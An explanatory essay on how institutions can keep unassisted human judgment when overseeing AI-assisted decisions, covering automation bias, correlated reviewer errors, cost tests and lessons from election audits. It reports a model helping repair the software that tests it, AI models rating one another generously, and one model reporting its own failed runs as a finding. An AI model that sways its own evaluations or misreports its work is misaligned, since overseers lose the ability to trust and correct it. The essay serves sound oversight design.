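# Keeping unassisted human judgment in high-stakes oversight: methods, costs and enforcement

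## What unassisted judgment is and why institutions try to keep some of it

An unassisted judgment is one that a person reaches without AI output on the question at issue. Until recently almost every official judgment was unassisted. The term is useful now because people who check important decisions increasingly use AI to do so, sometimes the same AI whose work they are reviewing.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described such a case in early 2026. Before it releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, and two executives then decide which level of protection it requires. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report that accompanies the release) reports that staff, under time pressure, used the model itself to debug the software that ran its tests, analyse the results and fix faults. The company acknowledged that a model with bad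 aims could influence the tools used to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It judged the risk insignificant, partly because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have such aims and partly because it had found no sign of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because some of the evidence presumably came from test software that the model had helped to repair. People made the final decision, but it is unclear how much of their information had reached them independently of the model.

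An overseer is a person or body with authority to check, approve, correct or stop a decision or a system. Examples are Anthropic's chief executive, a doctor who reads scans with a diagnostic tool, and an appeals board. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers whose judgment is part of the decision, like the doctor, from those who can only correct it afterwards, like the board. Assistance is AI output on the matter under review that an overseer receives before giving a verdict. An overseer with full authority can still add nothing to that output, which is why Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgment.

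### Degrees of assistance

A spell-checker changes the wording of a verdict but not the grounds for it. A search tool determines what the overseer reads, and the overseer cannot easily notice what is missing from the results. A summary also determines which parts of the record count. The system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed the model's behavior in training by sampling several tens of thousands of transcripts and relying largely on summaries written by other Claude models. A recommendation supplies the verdict, and drafted reasons add an argument for it. An overseer who is given both only has to agree, when they would otherwise have had to look for grounds and might have found none.

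The order is rough, because a summary that omits the decisive fact can do more harm than a recommendation the overseer has the time and material to test. The form of help still matters. In Spatola's research, direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than support for deliberation, and people given direct answers missed even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. Advice can also change the question people are answering without anyone noticing. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, in simulated bail and sentencing decisions.

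An abstention requirement, a rule that bars a named person from using AI for a named task, has to list the tools that remain allowed. A ban on "AI" that still permits an ordinary search engine may let in an AI-written answer at the top of the results page.

### How two reviewers come to miss the same error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It takes two forms in the research Green reviews: people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Police in London who used a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots' error rates reached around 55%,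 even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the fault.

Other evidence is more favorable to human overseers. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (June 2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine in ten of those cases. Their corrections caught hundreds of blood clots that the tool alone would have missed. American judges do worse, according to Green. They often override a risk score's recommendation of release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Laux regards the record on such biases as still open to debate, and points to the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's prediction even though it is more accurate than a person's.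 The radiology result covers only cases where doctor and machine disagreed, so it would not include errors that both made.

Errors of that sort decide what a second reviewer is worth. Two judges or tools have correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of faulty decisions that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is then:

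p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their scores. That covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1−p)).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of faults. If r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty decisions, 55 then get through, where an institution that assumed independence would expect ten. If r = 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

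The formula also shows why a weaker reviewer can be the better choice. Suppose an AI check misses 10% of faults. A person who works with the same AI misses only 5%, but their misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, so the pair miss about 3.8%. A person who works alone misses 20%, but if those misses are unrelated to the AI's, the pair miss only 2%. This advantage disappears once the unassisted person's correlation with the AI rises above roughly 0.15, which may well happen because some cases are hard for everyone. Two people with the same training will overlook the same faint signs even without AI. Leaving the AI out removes only the part of the correlation that the AI caused. The formula also doesn't account for false alarms, where a review reports an error that isn't there, and a second reviewer will usually add some.

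Automation bias raises r directly, because a reviewer who adopts the AI's verdict also adopts its misses. Shared lineage may also raise r between two AI models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 simulated investigations, in which one Claude model probed its behaviour and another, Claude Mythos Preview, scored it. Mythos Preview then reviewed the written assessment of the model's alignment, flagging several omissions but reporting "no material misrepresentations". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a different release, objects to this kind of arrangement because agreement among evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that the model is unsafe.

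A common-cause failure is one fault or shared influence that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once. An institution can detect correlated errors by counting them over many cases, but a common-cause failure may happen only once, with no sign of it in earlier data. If the investigator, judge and reviewer are all Claude models, a flaw in their shared training could make all three fail together, and a correlation r estimated from ordinary cases would give little warning.

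Extra rounds of checking do not solve the problem if each round has the same weakness. Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark case, told a federal court in August 2025 that his brief had gone through three rounds of review by AI programs. He had not checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found much of his account incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the cases, but on either version no step in the process included checking the cases themselves. Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI-Generated Cases* quotes judges in another matter, who observed that an AI search engine will affirm that fabricated cases are real.

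### Three reasons, and the measures they call for

The arithmetic supports one reason for keeping unassisted judgment, which is to catch errors that the AI shares. This requires a reviewer that is independent of the AI, but the formula doesn't require that reviewer to be human. A second tool would work if it failed on different cases, whereas a person who has already read the AI's answer might not be independent enough.

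A separate concern is whether people can still take over if an AI system goes down, its owner withdraws it, or it fails so badly that someone has to do the job by hand. The World Economic Forum's July article argues that this ability decays just when it matters, because people learn to supervise a task by doing it, and the AI now does it. If so, better AI would weaken oversight. The article's hypothetical example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and slowly gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article concedes that Anthropic's own research on AI use does not predict wholesale deskilling. The worry is older than language models. Green traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation," in which institutions automate a task because the machine outperforms people, then ask those people to monitor the machine, which is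 harder than the original job.

Legitimacy here refers to the view that some decisions must be a person's own. Green reports the argument that justice to individuals requires human judgment wherever a decision depends on ethics and context, and notes that people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But he also cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do, and allows that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Error rates cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether a decision's legitimacy comes from its quality or from the person who answers for it.

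An institution can serve any one of these purposes without serving the others. A second AI whose errors were wholly independent of the first's would catch faults but would not keep anyone able to do the work. Doctors who practise without their diagnostic tool one day a month keep their skill, but every live diagnosis still depends on the tool as much as before. A judge who deliberates alone makes the decision her own, but it may be no more accurate, and she may well repeat the omissions of an AI summary if she read one first.

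Five measures respond to these needs. AI-free deliberation is a stage of decision-making in which a rule bars AI tools, as court rules on AI may do for judges, and it mainly serves legitimacy. In a judgment-first procedure, the overseer records a verdict before seeing the AI's answer and may revise it afterwards, with the change logged. This protects one independent opinion per case and also gives the overseer some practice. In an unassisted second review, another person judges the same case without AI and without seeing the first verdict, which addresses shared error most directly. A diversity mandate requires that advice come from tools that differ in specified ways, so that they are less likely to fail together, but it does nothing for human skill or legitimacy. In a manual reversion drill, people practise doing the work at scheduled times without their usual automated tool, as pilots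 do when they fly by hand, so that they are able to take over.

### Where the proposals come from

No single author put these five together. Green argues against the usual alternative, in which the AI advises and a person signs off. Of the 41 policy documents on government algorithms that he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches works. A token signature gets round a ban on solely automated decisions. People with discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Explanations of the algorithm's output, the most popular aid to meaningful review, can make people more likely to trust the algorithm when it is wrong.

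Green also objects on political grounds that such policies make bad algorithms look legitimate and shift blame from agency heads and vendors to front-line staff. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts re-arrest, provided that it did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences.

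Green would let agencies use algorithms, but only after justifying each one in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and winning public approval. People would decide alone by default, except where a decision needs little discretion and a trustworthy algorithm exists. He also considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green's work is strong evidence against assisted oversight as governments practise it, but weaker support for unassisted judgment, because people who oversee an algorithm badly may also decide badly without one.

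Laux starts from the same doubts about overseers and asks how to design institutions that expect them to fail. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their rules. Laux derives six principles for the oversight of AI:

- justification, which includes proof that overseers are competent;
- periodical mandates, such as the rotation of auditors;
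- collective decisions;
- limited competence, so that no oversight body can extend its powers unchecked;
- justiciability and accountability, through appeals and liability;
- transparency about how the oversight itself works.

They can conflict. Rotation keeps auditors from growing too close to their clients, and it also costs expertise.

Of Laux's principles, the one on collective decisions is the most relevant to second reviews. The European Commission's draft AI Act, which he was writing about in 2023, required at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. He thinks a pair may guard against bad motives, but that an institution hoping for better judgment should add a third member, and he warns that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. He does not ask overseers to give up AI. He thinks complex systems may be impossible to audit without it, and he proposes a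 duty to disclose its use. His principles therefore support separate and accountable reviewers, but requiring a reviewer to work without AI has to be justified by the case for independence.

The two World Economic Forum articles, which give their authors' views and not the organisation's, come closest to asking for unassisted competence for its own sake. The June article calls it "cognitive sovereignty", the ability to use judgment built on years of experience independently of the machine, and urges boards to invest in people who have it. It proposes none of the five measures. The July article proposes one, structured practice without the system, which it says institutions should require of knowledge workers. It does not specify how often people should practise or on which tasks.

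## What it costs to leave the AI out

A rule that keeps AI out of some part of oversight has four possible drawbacks. Reviewers may be less accurate without the tool, they will usually need more time, decisions may come later, and reviewers may raise more false alarms, each of which someone has to investigate. These drawbacks do not always occur together. A slow review takes staff time but causes no delay if nobody is waiting for the decision, and a very suspicious reviewer can catch nearly every fault while objecting to one sound decision in three.

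### Measuring the costs before adopting a rule

An institution can measure most of this in one trial on old cases. It collects past decisions whose right outcome it now knows, plants errors in some of them, and assigns them at random to reviewers who use the AI and reviewers who don't. It also runs the AI alone on the same cases to find out whether the assisted reviewers contributed anything. Published cases are a poor choice because the model may have learned their outcomes in training.

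The loss in accuracy is the difference between the two groups in the share of faulty decisions they miss. The institution should record which faults each reviewer misses, not just how many, because a second reviewer adds little if they miss the same faults as the AI. Real faults are usually too rare to fill such a trial, so it needs planted ones. The trial needs about 200 faulty cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one at the usual 5% significance level.

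Emma Wiles of Boston University and a team from Boston Consulting Group used planted errors to study whether managers review work differently when they think an AI "employee" produced it. According to the consultancy newsletter Confluence (2026), participants had 20 minutes to review five documents, all with known errors. The researchers could count missed errors this way, but they could not measure how often reviewers reject a sound document, because the set contained none.

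To measure false alarms, an institution has to include plenty of sound cases and scale the result to its real workload. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a year and 1% are faulty. Unassisted reviewers who catch 80% of the faults and object to 5% of the sound decisions will raise 80 justified alarms and 495 false ones. If assisted reviewers object to only 3% of sound decisions, leaving the AI out adds 198 false alarms a year, and the staff time spent clearing them is part of the cost.

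METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides a usable design for measuring the extra staff time needed to work without AI. METR's researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An institution would replace one of the groups with people who use no AI and compare how long each group takes to reach the same quality. The pilot also suggests that working without AI loses more time with each better model, at least on work of this kind, where participants can measure their own progress.

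Delay needs a separate measurement, from when a file is ready to when someone decides it, because waiting time depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and a single reviewer can handle an average of μ a day, with handling times that also vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average case then takes 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to decision. With eight arrivals a day and a capacity of ten, that is half a day. If working without AI cuts capacity to nine, each case takes only 11% more work, but the delay doubles to a full day. The same change would add little delay at an institution with plenty of spare capacity.

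### How much accuracy is at stake

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. For the older one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, each of which reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. These papers provided 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average member of the better group outscored about 69% of the other group.

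People with AI did clearly better than people without it (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where the AI alone was better than the people alone, adding people made the result worse, so the negative figure is not an argument for leaving the AI out.

The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the combination seemed to do better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.19), although with only 34 comparisons the true effect could be zero. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own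 (g = −0.54). Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference.

One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Without the AI, people's accuracy was 14 points lower on the hotel reviews and nine points lower on the birds, so leaving the AI out can reduce accuracy even where the person is the better judge. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain why a less accurate AI helped so much with the birds.

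All of this evidence predates the current models, and most of the systems were not generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI only, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), so the average assisted person outscored about 70% of the unassisted. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), and the gap was slightly larger than in the earlier data. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten comparisons also tested the AI by itself.

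In the 2026 data, the AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Oversight consists largely of such tasks, so leaving the AI out could reduce accuracy considerably. Results were also better when people and AI did separate parts of the work, which hints that a rule might let AI check citations, for example, while leaving the verdict to people. But the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

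An institution can't reliably estimate from these averages how much accuracy it would lose by leaving the AI out. Over 90% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, and they omit long-term effects such as loss of skill, which is one of the main reasons for keeping unassisted work. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the models now in use. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family audit more, but they warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

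### Where current models beat staff, and where they don't

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability report, found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimization tasks. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news account of the report, adds that the researchers often could not find experts able to outdo the best models.

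Three days earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with earlier models, in which work by the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of an employee's grading criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, and the criteria the models met may have been mainly the easy ones. An overseer's job is largely to catch mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment for one of the tasks. It set the limit on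 answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tasks are sorted by whether someone can check the answer quickly, as they can when the task is to make code run faster. The Epoch AI test included choosing what to study and designing a clear chart, and there too models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Models also did poorly on the judgment tasks in METR's report. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes this result, although the best model came close and every model had clearly failed a year before. One weakness of the coding result is that METR estimated rather than measured the human working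 times for 31 of the 36 new tasks.

How much accuracy overseers lose without AI therefore depends on what they have to decide. Reviewers probably lose a lot if a rule stops them from using AI to look for bugs in code. They may lose much less if it stops them from asking AI whether the evidence for a decision is sufficient, but this is an inference, because neither organisation compared assisted with unassisted overseers.

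Reviewers probably also lose less by leaving the AI out when they are judging an AI's work. Antipov reports that in METR's tests, models agreed fairly well with the researchers when grading weaker models' work, but overrated work by models as strong as themselves or stronger. Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's tasks 0.2 points higher than a human expert did, on a scale from zero to one. A laboratory is in this position when it uses its existing model to help assess a more capable one.

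Whether a person judges better than the AI also depends on how much time they have. In a test of grading critiques of philosophical arguments, the best models beat METR's estimate for experts given five minutes, but no public model matched specialists given 15. An institution that cuts review time to save money may turn a reviewer who was better than the AI into one who is worse, and so get little from the unassisted judgment it still pays for.

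### The argument for deferring to the AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks that in some situations a person who is less accurate than the AI should have no part in the process. In his February 2026 talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*, he argued that overseeing an AI adviser requires people to know when they need its advice, and that they don't know this. They mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they feel sure of themselves and follow the AI less often in the cases where its advice would help most.

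If this is right, telling overseers to be more careful does not help, because the cases that need care don't look like they need it. Himmelreich proposes that people commit in advance to accepting the AI's verdict, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. Where people fail to make this commitment, he argues, third parties may make it for them. For instance, a hospital might require its doctors to accept a diagnostic tool's answer on a certain kind of scan.

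The fake hotel review results fit this argument well. If the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two was right in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). People who knew when to defer to the AI could have come close to that, but they got 69%, less than the AI alone. The bird results fit the argument badly, as do the radiologists in the World Economic Forum's June article, who were usually right when they overrode an AI tool. So Himmelreich's claim seems to hold for some overseers and not for others. An institution can find out whether it holds for its own overseers by checking how often their overrides are correct.

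A more general argument comes from preemptionism, the view in the philosophy of expertise that a better authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, not simply join them. Linda Zagzebski developed the view for human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) formulates a version for AI and sets out the track-record argument for it. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you do best by adopting its answer every time, because if you let your own reasons override it, you will be wrong more often over many cases.

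Lange rejects the view for three reasons. An authority may not have considered everything you know, and an AI's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has. People can also become stuck with a bad authority, which is harder to notice when the authority shows no hesitation and shapes what they read. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output has no grounds left for her belief.

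On the alternative he proposes, the AI's answer counts as strong evidence alongside one's own. In practice people would still defer to it unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

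This is closer to preemptionism than it looks, because the user still defers in ordinary cases. The last condition also requires the kind of self-knowledge that Himmelreich says people lack. But it does give a reason for some unassisted work, since a person who reads the AI's answer first may never form the independent reasons that would lead them to doubt it.

### What a less accurate reviewer adds

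The track-record argument is about what one person should believe. An institution can collect both the human's and the AI's verdicts and use the disagreements. The less accurate reviewer then adds information as long as the two err on different cases.

Suppose an AI and an unassisted person each judge the same 1,000 cases as sound or faulty. The AI is right in 90% of them and the person in 70%, and their errors are unrelated.

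| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The person and the AI agree on 660 cases, and their shared verdict is wrong in 30 of them, or 4.5%. They disagree on the other 340, and the AI is wrong in 70 of those, or 21%. Comparing the AI's verdicts with the person's therefore separates a fairly safe group of cases from a risky one that contains 70 of the AI's 100 errors.

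The preemptionist is still right that an institution choosing between the two verdicts should always take the AI's, because the AI is right almost four times out of five even in the disputed cases. The person's work then changes nothing. It becomes useful only if disagreement leads to something else, such as a closer examination. If a senior examiner gets 90% of the disputed cases right, the total rises from 900 correct decisions to 936 (630 where the person and the AI agreed, plus 306 disputed cases). If the examiner is no better than the first person, at 70%, the total falls to 868. To match the AI, the examiner must get 270 of the 340 disputed cases right, or about 79%. Disputed cases are likely to be harder than average, so the institution should measure the examiner's accuracy on those rather than on the whole caseload.

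This also answers part of Himmelreich's objection. He describes people who see the AI's advice and then judge badly whether to follow it. The person in the example never makes that choice, because someone else settles the dispute. His argument is a good reason not to let overseers override an AI at will, but a much weaker reason not to ask them for an independent verdict.

The reply fails when the person and the AI make too many of the same errors. Suppose the person is still right in 70% of cases but catches only 20 of the AI's 100 errors, instead of the 70 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.36. They disagree on 240 cases, and the AI is right in 220 of those. The senior examiner, at 90% accuracy, gets 216 right, so the procedure makes four more wrong decisions than the AI alone. With this examiner, the procedure beats the AI alone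 only if the person catches more than 25 of the AI's errors, which means a correlation below about 0.33.

It also fails when the person is close to guessing. Someone who is right half the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's, disagrees with the AI as often when it is right as when it is wrong, so their disagreement doesn't help identify the AI's errors. The participants who judged hotel reviews were close to this, at 55% accuracy.

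Sometimes the institution has no better examiner to turn to and can only block a decision or let it through. The person's objection can still be worth acting on if wrongful approvals are much worse than wrongful blocks. If half the cases are faulty, for example, and the reviewers are the same two as before, a case the AI approves has a 10% chance of being faulty, which rises to 21% if the person objects. If a wrongful approval is eight times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is the better choice once the chance of a fault exceeds one in nine (about 11%), so the objection changes the decision.

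Faults are usually much rarer than that. If only 1% of cases are faulty, the person's objection raises the chance of a fault in a case the AI approved from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. Blocking the case would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval did more than about 380 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That might be true of releasing a dangerous AI model, but hardly of most paperwork, so any test of whether a review is worthwhile has to account for the harm an error would do.

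The reply also weakens as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99% of 1,000 cases and the person still in 70%, they disagree on 304, and the AI is wrong in only seven of those. The examiner would have to be right in almost 98% of disputes before the extra work did any good. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. They measured mostly software tasks, not accuracy in oversight. Even so, an institution that ran its trial a year ago probably tested a much weaker AI than the one it would now leave out, so it should run the trial again.

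## Choosing which decisions get unassisted review

An institution that has measured what it loses by leaving AI out must still choose which decisions to review without it, because few institutions can accept that loss everywhere. It can list the decisions in which AI plays a part, ask the same six questions about each, and then assign each to full review (a person checks every case without AI), sampled review (a person checks a random selection without AI) or no unassisted review.

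The list should contain decisions rather than tools, because staff may use the same tool for both trivial and grave decisions. Each entry should give the number of cases a year, what the AI contributes (a search, a summary or a recommendation) and the consequences of a wrong decision. The list should include decisions where staff use AI on their own initiative.

### Six screening questions

One criterion is whether the harm can be reversed. A benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment can restore the money later, but it can't give back a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. A right of appeal makes a decision reversible only if the people harmed notice the error and manage to complain, so the agency should check how many wrong decisions it has actually reversed.

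One criterion is whether the AI or its maker has a stake in the outcome. The maker has one when its tool helps decide whether to renew the tool's contract. The AI has one, in a looser sense, when the decision is whether to retrain, replace or shut it down. Even if the AI wants nothing, METR's finding that models overrate work by models as strong as themselves is reason enough not to rely on a model's opinion of its successor. A stake tends to push errors in one direction, and a good record on thousands of neutral cases would not reveal this.

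An agency should consider whether one error would repeat across many cases. When 40 officials each misread a rule now and then, their mistakes are scattered, but if one model misapplies it, everyone to whom the rule applies gets the same wrong answer. The agency should therefore add up the loss over all of them. Repetition also makes the error easier to find, because even a modest random sample will probably contain an example. The risk of a repeated error is therefore usually a reason for sampled review.

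Some mistakes are soon obvious, as when an agency schedules too few staff and has a long queue by noon. With other decisions, only some mistakes come to light. A parole board may learn that it was wrong to release someone, but it never finds out whether a prisoner it kept inside would have stayed out of trouble. So an institution should ask whether it can check the result of a decision later, and whether it would find a mistake in time to prevent the harm. If either answer is no, it needs to catch the mistake in a review beforehand.

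The institution also has to test whether people can judge the evidence, by running a trial with planted errors. If reviewers do little better than guess, their review is worthless as a check, however large the possible loss, and it may do harm if other people become less careful because of it. The institution would then do better to demand evidence in a form that people can test, or to take a smaller, reversible step first. Sometimes people can judge one part of a case. For example, a doctor who can't assess how a model predicted a tumour's growth can still check whether the scan belongs to the right patient.

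Finally, the institution should ask whether legitimacy requires a human decision. If it does, the institution doesn't need to calculate whether the review's benefits justify its costs. But anyone who dislikes a new tool can appeal to legitimacy, so the institution should record the source of the requirement, such as a statute, a court ruling or the result of a public consultation.

A requirement of legitimacy puts a decision under full review whatever the other answers are. For the rest, review is worth considering only where people can judge the evidence. Irreversible harm, a stake, or a result that nobody can check in time then favors full review, and a repeatable error with small individual losses favors sampling. A benefits agency might end up with this:

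| Decision | Cases a year | What settles it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a benefit | 40,000 | Small, repairable losses; one error could repeat | Sampled |
| End a benefit for suspected fraud | 300 | Harm hard to undo; the law requires an official to decide | Full |
| Renew the AI tool's contract | 1 | The maker has a stake | Full |
| Set the daily staff rota | 250 | Errors show at once and cost little | None |

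### Testing whether a review is worth its cost

Where legitimacy doesn't settle the matter, the institution can estimate what it gains by reviewing one case:

value = q·d·L − c − f·D

Here q is the chance that the assisted process gets the case wrong, d is the chance that the review catches the error and someone corrects it, and L is the loss that the correction avoids. The review costs c, including any delay. The false-alarm rate is f, and each false alarm costs D.

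Suppose q is 1%, d is 30% and the loss from an error, L, is $1,000,000. The review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.3 × $1,000,000, or $3,000. If a review costs $800, and 5% of reviews raise a false alarm that costs $10,000, the average cost is $800 + 0.05 × $10,000, or $1,300. The institution gains an average of $1,700 per case. It breaks even when L is $1,300 ÷ 0.003, or about $433,000. For smaller losses, it should review only a sample of cases or none.

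Institutions can easily overestimate d, because it covers only errors that the assisted process has missed. If an unassisted reviewer misses 20% of all faults and an AI check misses 10%, the reviewer catches 80% of the faults the AI missed when their misses are unrelated, but only 44% when the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and 20% when it is 0.5. In the example above, the review is no longer worthwhile once d falls below 13%. It also stops being worthwhile if managers routinely overrule the reviewer, because an objection adds to d only when it leads to a correction.

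An institution unsure of its figures can run the test at both ends of the plausible range. If q could be from 0.1% to 3% and d from 10% to 50%, the same review might lose $1,200 per case or gain $13,700. A trial that narrows the range is then probably more useful than further argument about the average.

### Catastrophes too rare to measure

No trial will narrow the range much for rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator has approved 20 large dams and none has failed. The chance of this record is (1 − q)^20, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 14%, so the record is compatible with a true error rate of almost zero or of one in eight. The regulator knows even less about d, since its reviewers have never faced a real catastrophe and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

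The regulator can still ask how likely an error must be for the review to be worth its cost. Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion, the review costs $200,000, and 5% of reviews cause a needless delay costing $5 million. The expected cost is then $450,000 per approval, and the review is worth it if q·d exceeds 0.0045%. If d is 30%, the error rate must be above roughly one in 6,700. The regulator would need about 20,000 approvals without a failure to be 95% confident that its error rate was lower. It has only 20, so it should pay for the review.

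The regulator should set q to the average of the values it thinks possible, weighted by their probability, rather than to its best guess. A regulator that is 90% sure the chance of error is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand, should use about one in 10,000. That is 100 times its best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the best guess is too low.

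Under this reasoning, a large enough L will justify almost any review, so the regulator should insist on some evidence for d, such as planted faults that its reviewers caught, and compare the review with other precautions that the same money could buy. It also has to take D seriously, because blocking a safe drug can also lead to deaths. When both kinds of mistake are catastrophic and nobody can estimate how likely they are, the formula gives no usable answer.

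### What election audits show about checking machines

For frequent decisions, the most developed model of sampled review comes from elections. Voting machines had become too complex for anyone to prove their software correct, so Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed software independence, which means that an unnoticed fault in a voting system's software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing for this by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. If the adversary could change the result without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

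Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Officials can do this with a scanner that reads paper ballots, since they can count the paper by hand. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records doesn't allow this check, because its software wrote the only evidence.

The same experiment works for a decision made with AI. Suppose someone swapped the model for one that gave false advice whenever it suited them. A reviewer could find out only if the institution keeps evidence that the AI didn't produce, such as the claimant's original letter. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the AI's own summary is no more able to detect the swap than an official with a touch-screen machine.

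Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, which records who has voted. If it leaves no paper record, he argues, officials must trust its software even in an election with paper ballots, because they can't otherwise tell whether the number of ballots is right. An agency has the same problem if it draws its sample from a list of cases that the AI compiled.

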